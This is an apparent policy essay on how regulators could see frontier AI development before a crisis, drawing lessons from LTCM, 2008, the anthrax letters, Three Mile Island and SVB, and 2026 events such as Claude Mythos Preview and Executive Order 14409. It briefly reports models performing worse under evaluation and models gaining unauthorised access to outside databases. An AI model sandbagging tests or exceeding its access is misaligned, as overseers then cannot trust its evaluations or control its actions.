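# What regulators need to see in frontier AI development before a crisis

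## What it means for a regulator to see a sector

Regulators of banks, medicines and power plants collect information about the firms they oversee long before anything goes wrong. Banks file regular returns on their loans and debts. Drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work inside nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts these last two cases with the practice in AI. Officials who lack such information have to work out during an emergency who does what and who owes what to whom, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis. They mostly lack it for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google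 DeepMind. Much of what these companies know about their models is not shared outside the company.

*Visibility* is a regulator's ability to know, in time to act, what firms in a sector are doing and what risks follow from it. A bank supervisor has visibility if she learns, while lenders are still willing to lend, that a bank is funding thirty-year mortgages with money it has to borrow again every few days. A *sector map* is an organised, regularly updated record of a sector's firms, activities, exposures and dependencies. A map of the banking sector would include which banks have lent to which others, how much, and when repayment is due.

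Regulators need both because of *information asymmetry*, which means that the regulated firm knows more about its own activity and risk than the regulator does. A bank's loan officers know that a large borrower has begun to miss payments well before a supervisor does. *Systemic risk* is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one activity spreads through a whole system, as when a bank cannot repay other banks and the losses cause some of them to fail. The term has other meanings in writing on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for risks from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and notes that the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

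A rule's *perimeter* is the set of firms and activities it covers. Banks in the EU need a licence to operate, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and supervisors can revoke it. A company that makes similar loans without taking deposits may fall outside the perimeter, and its risks can then grow without bank supervisors monitoring them.

### Information, understanding and the power to act

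To act on information, a regulator has to understand it and have both the legal power and the will to use it. People often confuse these conditions, and assume that a government with access to the models has the matter under control. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, list gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries and institutional weaknesses as separate problems. They observe that even if scientists closed every gap in understanding, developers would still hold facts that policymakers lack.

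Even if a developer handed over every test result it had, an official would still have to judge what the scores mean, which is hard. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) do not measure the skill they claim to measure, and in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that it is difficult for regulators to turn a benchmark result into a level of risk, and harder still to set a clear limit on that risk. Developers themselves cannot always predict how a new model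 will behave, so a regulator with full access to their files would face the same uncertainty.

A regulator can have access and still lack power and will. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a small division of the US Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that this could make the centre's findings less independent, while others think closer ties to the White House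 could bring it more money and influence.

A regulator can have the power to demand information and still not know where to look. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that they would have no sign that a system used only inside a company exists.

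### Where the facts arise

A frontier model goes through several stages, which overlap in practice, and different people learn different things at each.

Seeing a sector begins with hardware. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers either own or rent them. The chip maker therefore knows what it sold, the data-centre operator knows how much capacity is running, and the developer knows what the capacity is for. Purchases on this scale are hard to hide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judged that rival countries probably have high visibility into one another's AI projects for as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They warned that this could change, and it might if developers spread training over many smaller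 sites. Regulators also cannot tell from a chip count alone whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or serving customers.

Once training starts, the circle of people who know narrows to the developer. Its staff know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how they dealt with them. Companies usually disclose little about training data, to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and security, though silence can also cover the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The gap matters for safety because filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, and an official who knows nothing of the data cannot tell whether anyone filtered it. Nor can outside scientists repeat the work to find out, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the fact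 that a large training run has begun is commercially sensitive, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) remark in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Testing gives a few outsiders access to frontier models. The developer runs its own evaluations and decides which results to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also examines models before release, but under voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* shows how much its access depends on others. In a letter published in September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The British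 AI minister has since said that the institute is testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The administration had not published the framework for the American review when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in October, so the public did not know which models it covered.

*Internal deployment* comes next. It is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without release. The gap between what the developer and the regulator can see is widest here. Staff may use versions without the usual refusals, and may let them write code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how anyone uses them. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosures that its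 staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the preview version. Outsiders know this because the company chose to publish it, even though details of internal use can reveal research strategy to competitors, push them to speed up, or draw the attention of regulators.

Internal use also affects the pace of future releases. When a developer has AI systems do the research and engineering that produce its next systems, which is called AI R&D automation, that pace depends on work that no outsider can follow. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI in this way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models*).

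The wider world can first examine the model when it is released. Users report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors measure their own products against it, whether or not the developer wants them to. But they are examining a finished product, released on a date the company chose. It has filters and refusals that the internal version may lack, and they can learn little from it about the training data, the failed tests or the months of use inside the firm. It may not be the company's best model either. Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the public ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relayed an Axios report of November 2026, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, that the unreleased models there are far more capable. That account is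 second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, though it is consistent with what Bengio and colleagues state. A regulator who watches only releases will tend to underestimate what the industry can do at the time.

After a model is released, knowledge about it is spread among its developer, customers and users. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the requests, but the customer knows what the answers are for. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it may not see how the model is used at all. Users continue to find abilities and faults that nobody knew of. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, a user discovered that a single odd string of letters made it malfunction (Anderljung and colleagues). A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in many places at once. This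 is systemic risk, as the term is used in banking, and tracing it requires a record of who depends on which model. Bengio and colleagues find that developers, regulators and policymakers all struggle to follow the full range of uses.

### The evidence dilemma

The best systems become noticeably more capable from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years, so governments have to decide while the evidence is still coming in. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this an "evidence dilemma". Ziosi (2026) takes up the term in *Trust but Verify*, a November report by a Carnegie Endowment team under Scott Singer, and explains that a government that responds too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society open to serious harm.

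Several early rules select the models they cover by the computing power used in training. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's performance by using more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Delay is dangerous too. The Carnegie team reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were once hypothetical. *The Closing Window* sets an earlier deadline than most, arguing that governments should know when to restrain development before anyone builds systems able to automate AI research. It warns that without visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

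Early policy can ease the dilemma if it is designed to produce evidence. California's 2025 frontier AI law takes this approach, following the "trust but verify" principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The checking is the weaker part so far. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight needs information that only oversight could force companies to disclose.

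The idea of starting with information predates these laws. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier AI: safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and ways to enforce the standards. They named four routes to visibility: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits by the regulator or a third party, and protection for whistleblowers. Because a government file on frontier models would attract thieves, the group advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and to let few people see it. They also noted that companies use models internally before release, and suggested that governments might eventually need to license development as well as deployment.

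Opponents of early reporting duties argue that such duties make firms spend money and researchers' time on risks that are still speculative, under rules that may be based on a wrong guess and become hard to change. They also argue that the burden falls hardest on small developers and could slow safety research.

Anderljung and colleagues granted much of this in 2023. They warned against premature rules and acknowledged that regulation can strengthen established companies, some of which employed members of the group. They proposed that governments begin with the less burdensome measures, standards and visibility, and keep licensing for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder methods looked inadequate. Incidents since then have weakened the charge that the risks are speculative. The objection about burden still stands, and its strength depends on how much information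 a regulator asks for and how much of it firms already record.

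## What happened when regulators met a crisis without the facts

Reporting duties cost firms money every year, but the harm from not having them becomes clear only in a crisis. Official inquiries into several past crises established what regulators knew, when they learned it, and whether knowing earlier would have changed much.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) examines the near-failure of LTCM, a hedge fund, in September 1998. GAO is the audit office of the US Congress, and a hedge fund is a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. LTCM bought bonds its traders thought were underpriced, sold very similar bonds they thought were overpriced, and waited for the prices to converge. The gap on each pair was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. At the end of 1997 it had about $28 of assets for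 every dollar of its own capital. By the following August it also held derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) with a face value of about $1.4 trillion, though GAO cautioned that face value is a poor guide to the money at risk.

Nobody outside LTCM knew how large its positions were. The fund had about 20,000 transactions outstanding with more than 75 firms, and each firm could see only its own. The accounts the fund sent them contained little information about where its bets were concentrated. The firms accepted this because of the partners' reputations, the fund's record of high returns and their own profits from its business, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). Government supervisors relied on the lenders to restrain the fund. Days before officials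 visited LTCM, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money".

Several agencies already held part of the information. Over the winter of 1997–98 the Federal Reserve surveyed large banks about their dealings with hedge funds, and LTCM came up by name. The banks' procedures looked adequate on paper, but examiners did not verify what the banks did in practice. In March 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, received LTCM's annual statement, which listed the 28-to-1 leverage and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. CFTC staff reviewed it along with over a thousand others and found no breaches of the rules. They had no power to judge whether a fund was taking too much risk. Some large securities firms also volunteered lists of the 20 largest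 exposures in their derivatives businesses, but they subtracted any collateral they held, so LTCM, whose trades were mostly collateralised, never appeared. The lists did not usually name the other party in any case. GAO found that no agency thought its own information important enough to share with the others.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, investors everywhere rushed into safer assets, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion in a month. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) heard of the trouble from people in the market and questioned the broker-dealers it regulated. Their answers suggested that any exposure lay in affiliated companies outside its authority. LTCM's partners contacted the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in early September. On Sunday 20 September, New York Fed and Treasury officials went to the fund's offices in Connecticut, where the New York Fed learned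 from an oral presentation how large the positions were. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) records that the New York Fed had no authority over the fund, did not see its books and made no independent analysis of the partners' figures. The CFTC had authority to audit LTCM, but the Treasury told it about the fund's problems only on 23 September, according to the chronology in GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management*. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets judged that the fund could have defaulted that day.

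The New York Fed used the three days it had to bring the creditors together. It first called Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, then UBS, then a dozen more. An outside group's offer for the portfolio interrupted the talks on the 23rd and fell through around midday. That evening, fourteen firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for 90 percent of it. No public money went into the fund. The New York Fed provided the premises and urged the firms to find the least disruptive solution, but its president testified that its officials took no part in discussing the terms.

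The partners bore much of the cost. Their stake fell from about $1.6 billion at the start of the year to $30 million in November. The fourteen firms had their money back by December 1999. If LTCM had defaulted, its 17 largest counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades) might have lost $3 billion to $5 billion in total, but regulators thought the firms could survive this. Federal Reserve officials were more worried that everyone would sell at once and that some markets would stop working. Critics replied that the intervention would encourage other large institutions to take more risk because they would expect the Fed to step in again.

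GAO concluded that even if the agencies had pooled their information, they might have missed the danger, because they all measured exposure after subtracting collateral. They would have needed gross figures, added up across banks and securities firms. GAO wanted Congress to consider giving the SEC and CFTC power to supervise the affiliates where securities firms did much of this business. At four large firms, the average share of assets held outside the regulated broker-dealer rose from 22 percent in 1994 to 41 percent in 1998. The President's Working Group asked only for more power to collect and verify information. Some Federal Reserve officials objected even to that, because investors might assume that the government would rescue any firm it watched.

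### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG, 2008

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the investment banks at the New York Fed that week, were at the centre of the next crisis. Bear Stearns took part in the LTCM talks but declined to pay, while Lehman contributed about $100 million. By GAO's simple measure, Lehman was then as highly leveraged as LTCM, though the SEC pointed out that securities firms held assets that were less volatile. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme under which the five largest investment banks let it supervise their whole groups, so by 2008 the SEC had much of the access it had lacked in 1998.

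*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the SEC's inspector general, found that SEC staff had seen Bear Stearns's high leverage and its concentration in mortgage securities but had not made it reduce either. They did not foresee how fast its lenders would withdraw their money. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission that Congress set up, the firm had about $18 billion in cash on Monday 10 March 2008 and $2 billion by Thursday evening. Officials learned that night that it might not be able to open in the morning. The Federal Reserve made an emergency loan, and over the weekend JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm. To close the deal, the Fed lent about $29 billion against mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want.

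After that, SEC and Federal Reserve staff worked inside Lehman, and officials had six months to prepare for its failure. They still could not work out who would lose how much if it failed. The commission counted more than 900,000 derivatives contracts on Lehman's books. On Friday 12 September the government summoned the heads of the big banks to the New York Fed, much as it had done ten years earlier, and asked them to pay for a private solution. Barclays was to buy most of Lehman, and the other banks were to finance the assets it left behind. But British rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote before the bank could guarantee Lehman's trades, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday. A money-market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer pay investors back in full, and investors began pulling cash out of similar funds.

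AIG, a large insurer, was the worst case of regulators' ignorance. One of its units had promised to cover banks' losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities, without putting up collateral at signing for most of the contracts. State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision, which usually oversaw savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. The office's former director told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on these contracts was. The New York Fed began to grasp the scale of the problem over the Lehman weekend and lent AIG $85 billion that Tuesday. Federal commitments to the company eventually reached about $182 billion. The government got its money back with a profit, but nobody could have counted on that in September.

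The commission judged that the government was ill prepared and had added to the panic by acting inconsistently. Within six months, the government rescued Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and then rescued AIG. The commission also found that senior officials did not fully understand the financial system they oversaw, partly because important markets were so opaque.

### Anthrax letters, 2001

The anthrax investigation also began without a list of laboratories to check. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Scientists soon identified the strain as Ames, which laboratories used in research, so investigators next had to find out which laboratories had it.

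There was no complete register of laboratories that held anthrax. Under a 1996 law, a laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention if it shipped or received certain dangerous agents, but one that already had anthrax and never sent it anywhere did not have to register. The FBI therefore had to find the holders itself and collect more than a thousand samples from them. Investigators spent years on the wrong scientist, and the government paid several million dollars to settle his lawsuit. In its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the Justice Department concluded that the spores came from a flask at the Army's own research institute in Maryland and that a researcher there, who had killed himself in 2008, had acted alone. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

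The 1996 law covered transfers of listed agents but not possession. Congress closed that gap in 2002 by requiring every laboratory that possessed, used or transferred a listed agent to register, and requiring the FBI to screen the people with access. Rules for frontier AI that begin at release leave the same gap, because they don't cover internal deployment.

The register would have saved the FBI time at the start, but it would not have picked out a particular flask or employee. The Army institute was a well-known holder, and its scientists, including the man the Justice Department later blamed, helped the FBI to analyse the evidence. The background checks might have mattered more than the register.

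### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the vital facts had been written down more than a year before the accident, but they had not reached the people who ran the reactor.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Cooling water escaped, but the gauge the operators relied on showed the water level rising, so they thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at 9 percent of full power, and they did no serious damage.

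*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, describes what happened to the warning. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same mistake could well have uncovered the core, and he asked the company to send its customers clearer instructions. Colleagues in another department had doubts, no one answered them, and the company sent nothing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also knew about Davis-Besse, and in January 1978 one of its officials described how operators might misread such an event, but the agency did not notify the other plants. The Kemeny commission found that the agency had no systematic way to search individual plants' reports for problems that other plants might share.

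On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island with the reactor near full power. The operators saw the water level rise and cut back the pumps supplying cooling water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours and about half the core melted, though nobody established this for several years. Officials had to advise the public without knowing the state of the reactor. Two days into the accident, staff at the regulator's headquarters recommended an evacuation based on a radiation reading they had misunderstood. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and roughly 144,000 people left the area. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on health and that the main harm was mental distress. The clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

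The regulator could already have ordered new instructions for operators, and writing them would have cost very little. Three Mile Island is the clearest of these cases where information alone would probably have prevented the damage if it had reached the right people.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had found many problems with it. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had strong reason to rush to withdraw their money.

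The Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, seven weeks after the bank failed. At the time of the failure, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and some concerned its planning for a sudden loss of deposits. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems fast enough. They were still preparing a formal enforcement action when it collapsed.

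The run on Silicon Valley Bank was surprisingly fast. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on Friday. Officials closed it that Friday. On Sunday the government invoked the "systemic risk exception", a clause in banking law that allows it to protect deposits above the insurance limit, for both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had also failed. It announced that all depositors would have their money the following day, and it moved both businesses into "bridge banks", temporary banks that kept normal services going until buyers took over. Bloomberg Law's *Today's Policy Responses to Bank Failures Nod to Lessons of 2008* attributes the speed of the government's response to what officials learned in 2008. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, first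 estimated that its fund lost about $20 billion on Silicon Valley Bank, a loss covered by charges on the banking industry.

Experts disagree about why supervision failed. Barr's review partly blamed a 2019 decision to relax the rules for banks of this size and a policy change that made supervisors slower to act. Bruce Tuckman argues in CEPR's *SVB and Beyond* that failures to detect and punish problems mattered far more than the 2019 change. After studying the failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature, First Republic and Credit Suisse, the Group of Thirty (2024), a body of senior financiers, officials and academics, proposed that banks place more collateral with the central bank in advance, so that they can borrow immediately when depositors leave. Silicon Valley Bank tried to move collateral on its last day but ran out of time.

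### The case for preparing in advance

Paech and Cohen (2026), in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ask what the regulators of digital technology can learn from finance. They identify six challenges:

- information asymmetries between supervisors and firms;
- recognising systemic risk;
- adapting rules as markets change;
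- path dependency, which means that the timing of a rule limits what governments can do later;
- making regulation effective;
- coordinating between countries.

The paper draws on eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and the digital finance that followed, according to *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026), an announcement from LSE, Philipp Paech's university.

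Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, his summary of the paper, that trouble usually starts with the information gap. Before 2008, a "shadow banking" sector of some $60 trillion did much of what banks do, almost entirely out of regulators' sight. When its short-term funding dried up, the losses spread to money-market funds that held trillions more. Paech proposes setting reporting duties and disclosure standards before a crisis, like those governments eventually adopted for derivatives. He sees a similar danger in AI, where many firms depend on a few suppliers. Institutions that use the same model may all act the same way at once, and many of the suppliers are outside any financial regulator's authority.

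His remaining lessons are about how regulators should use the information. They should be able to act on a forecast of harm before the harm occurs. Rules should follow what an activity does and what risk it creates, whatever its legal form, so that officials can close a gap without a new statute. Delay lets business practices settle in and become hard to undo. His example is the EU's decision to exempt AI systems already in use before its postponed deadlines. He acknowledges that all this is expensive and that some of it will be harder than in finance, where supervisors at least agreed that they wanted stability. Governments that regulate digital technology disagree about privacy, competition and free expression, and Paech would have them cooperate where their interests align and accept differences elsewhere.

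Paech contrasts the chaotic, improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank, where officials followed procedures they had already prepared. He argues that people who have to invent a joint response during a crisis lose time and run into legal uncertainty, while each waits for the others to act.

The comparison is useful but not quite fair. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and did mostly ordinary banking in one country. Lehman had $639 billion, with derivatives and subsidiaries around the world. The FDIC has had the power to take over failing banks since the 1930s, but in September 2008 no American agency could do the same to an investment bank. Congress created that power in 2010. Officials also improvised over the weekend in March 2023, even though they had the tools ready. On Friday the FDIC announced that depositors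 above the insurance limit would get part of their money within a week and a claim on the rest. By Sunday the government had decided to pay them in full.

### Was information what officials lacked?

Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, and other officials later maintained that the Fed could not lawfully lend to Lehman because the firm lacked adequate collateral. The economist Laurence Ball's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) disputes this, arguing that Lehman had enough collateral for the loan it needed and that officials chose not to lend, partly for political reasons. On either account, another regulatory report would not have saved the firm. But better records of its contracts would have helped officials and investors estimate who stood to lose from the bankruptcy, which might have limited the panic.

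The Office of Thrift Supervision lacked information about AIG's derivatives even though it was entitled to examine the whole group and could have demanded the figures at any time. It was a small agency with little experience of derivatives, and AIG was making money. A mandatory return listing these contracts would have helped because it would have supplied the figures without anyone having to suspect a problem first. This is the best argument for routine reporting that the financial cases offer. It applies to AI developers too, because officials who must suspect a problem before they ask will usually ask late.

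LTCM shows that a regulator can have the relevant information and still miss the risk. The CFTC received the alarming numbers in a routine return and filed them away. Its staff had a mandate to check only for fraud and market manipulation, and the fund looked profitable and well capitalised. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a developer's quarterly reports on internal deployment if nobody is responsible for assessing what they mean for the wider system.

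The cases support collecting information in advance, but less uniformly than Paech's summary suggests. Missing or misdirected information was the main fault at Three Mile Island and a large part of the fault at AIG. At Silicon Valley Bank and Bear Stearns, officials had most of the information they needed but moved too slowly or not at all. More data would have shown them more problems when they were already failing to resolve the ones they knew about. In the anthrax case, a narrow law left officials without a list, but the list would have helped them only a little.

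Improvisation has also worked. The LTCM rescue followed no written plan, but it averted a default in three days without public money. It succeeded because a few solvent firms each stood to lose more from a default than from paying for the rescue, and because the New York Fed knew whom to call. The same method failed for Lehman, when the banks were themselves short of money and the one serious buyer needed permission from another government. Officials learned a great deal in the final days of both cases, but the participants' finances and the law affected the outcome more than what officials knew.

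Another example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of the hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service. Chatham House, a London policy institute that has studied past crises for lessons about AI, describes the response as informal and effective. Private companies led it and shared what they knew with Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, and by the evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. The attack still cost the health service £92 million. It exploited a known flaw, and routine maintenance could have blocked it. Some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice came too late.

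Unlike Paech, Chatham House treats the 2008 financial crisis as a relative success, because central banks and finance ministries already existed, understood how trouble spreads between banks, and could act fast with emergency powers. The two accounts largely cover different periods. Paech refers to the separate rescues and failures up to September 2008, while Chatham House refers to the wider programme of guarantees, capital and reform that followed, including the 2009 bank stress tests. Chatham House acknowledges that critics still dispute how well that programme worked, and that poorer countries had little say in the resulting rules.

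Chatham House cites COVID-19 as a case where improvisation failed, and links the pandemic to between 19 million and 36 million excess deaths worldwide. Lack of information was again only part of the problem. Governments argued about where the disease had come from and whose experts to believe, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. Chatham House concludes that governments should invest in AI safety institutes, networks for technical exchange and agreements negotiated before an AI crisis.

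It helped LTCM's creditors that they were few and an official could gather them quickly. There are also few frontier AI developers, and an official could get their leaders on a call within hours. But LTCM's creditors could solve their problem with their own money, and each could see that paying was cheaper than a default. An AI developer might have to stop using its best model while its rivals carried on, to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

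## How governments learned of and handled the AI events of 2026

In 2026 governments had to respond, sometimes within days, to AI events for which they had no settled procedure. Officials usually learned of these events from companies, in several cases months later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous to make generally available because of its hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Mythos found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, which are flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

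After the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about the possible effect on financial stability. They could do this quickly because they already oversaw the banks and knew whom to invite, but neither of their offices supervises AI developers.

Some people doubted that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, took the danger seriously but argued that it was no surprise, because Mythos was about as capable as its size and training compute would suggest, and people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years. Ball had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave the issue a prominent place. So the government had a forecast nine months before Mythos, but it had not settled who would decide what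 to do when such a model arrived. By May, according to the blogger thezvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Mythos and arguing with the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. Germany was also asking for access. The blogger believed, but wasn't sure, that Anthropic wanted to grant it and the US government was refusing.

The main international warning from financial regulators came around the end of August, when Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before they met in North Carolina. Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that Bailey thought the abilities of frontier models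 were growing faster than the safeguards, and that many countries had no effective procedure for managing how companies develop and release these models. Banks, insurers and payment firms often depend on the same cloud and software suppliers, so one successful attack on a supplier could disrupt many of them at once and spread to other countries.

Bailey wanted authorities to make sure that developers had adequate testing and release procedures before a powerful model became widely available, rather than leave banks to contain the risk afterwards. He also told financial firms to prepare for several failures at once, including having to rebuild critical systems from scratch. His letter as FSB chair has no legal force over developers, but bank supervisors do have power over banks. The European Central Bank ordered eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threats from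 new models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. His administration had been considering some form of model vetting since the spring. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made vetting compulsory, and that a draft Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with each model.

The final text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is voluntary and shortens the period to a maximum of 30 days. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

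- Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
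- The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that this process does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators to share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs.

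The order's thirty-day period ends when a developer releases a model to trusted partners, which may happen before the public release that news reports often cite. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff never makes such a release, so the order gives officials no information about internal deployment unless the developer volunteers it. The order also focuses on cyber capabilities and might miss a model that is dangerous in another way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers.

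The agencies met their 1 August deadline, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the announcement, but the White House kept the framework secret. Officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). That week, lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in October, according to Conner.

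There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them would tell attackers what the government can detect and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about which models the framework covers is harder to justify. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable and that some details should be classified. She points out that officials have for decades published the technical limits that trigger export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. This let developers predict whether a rule applied to them. She wants the same for AI, along with a time limit on reviews, written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed and the results.

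### The export-control order and GPT-5.6

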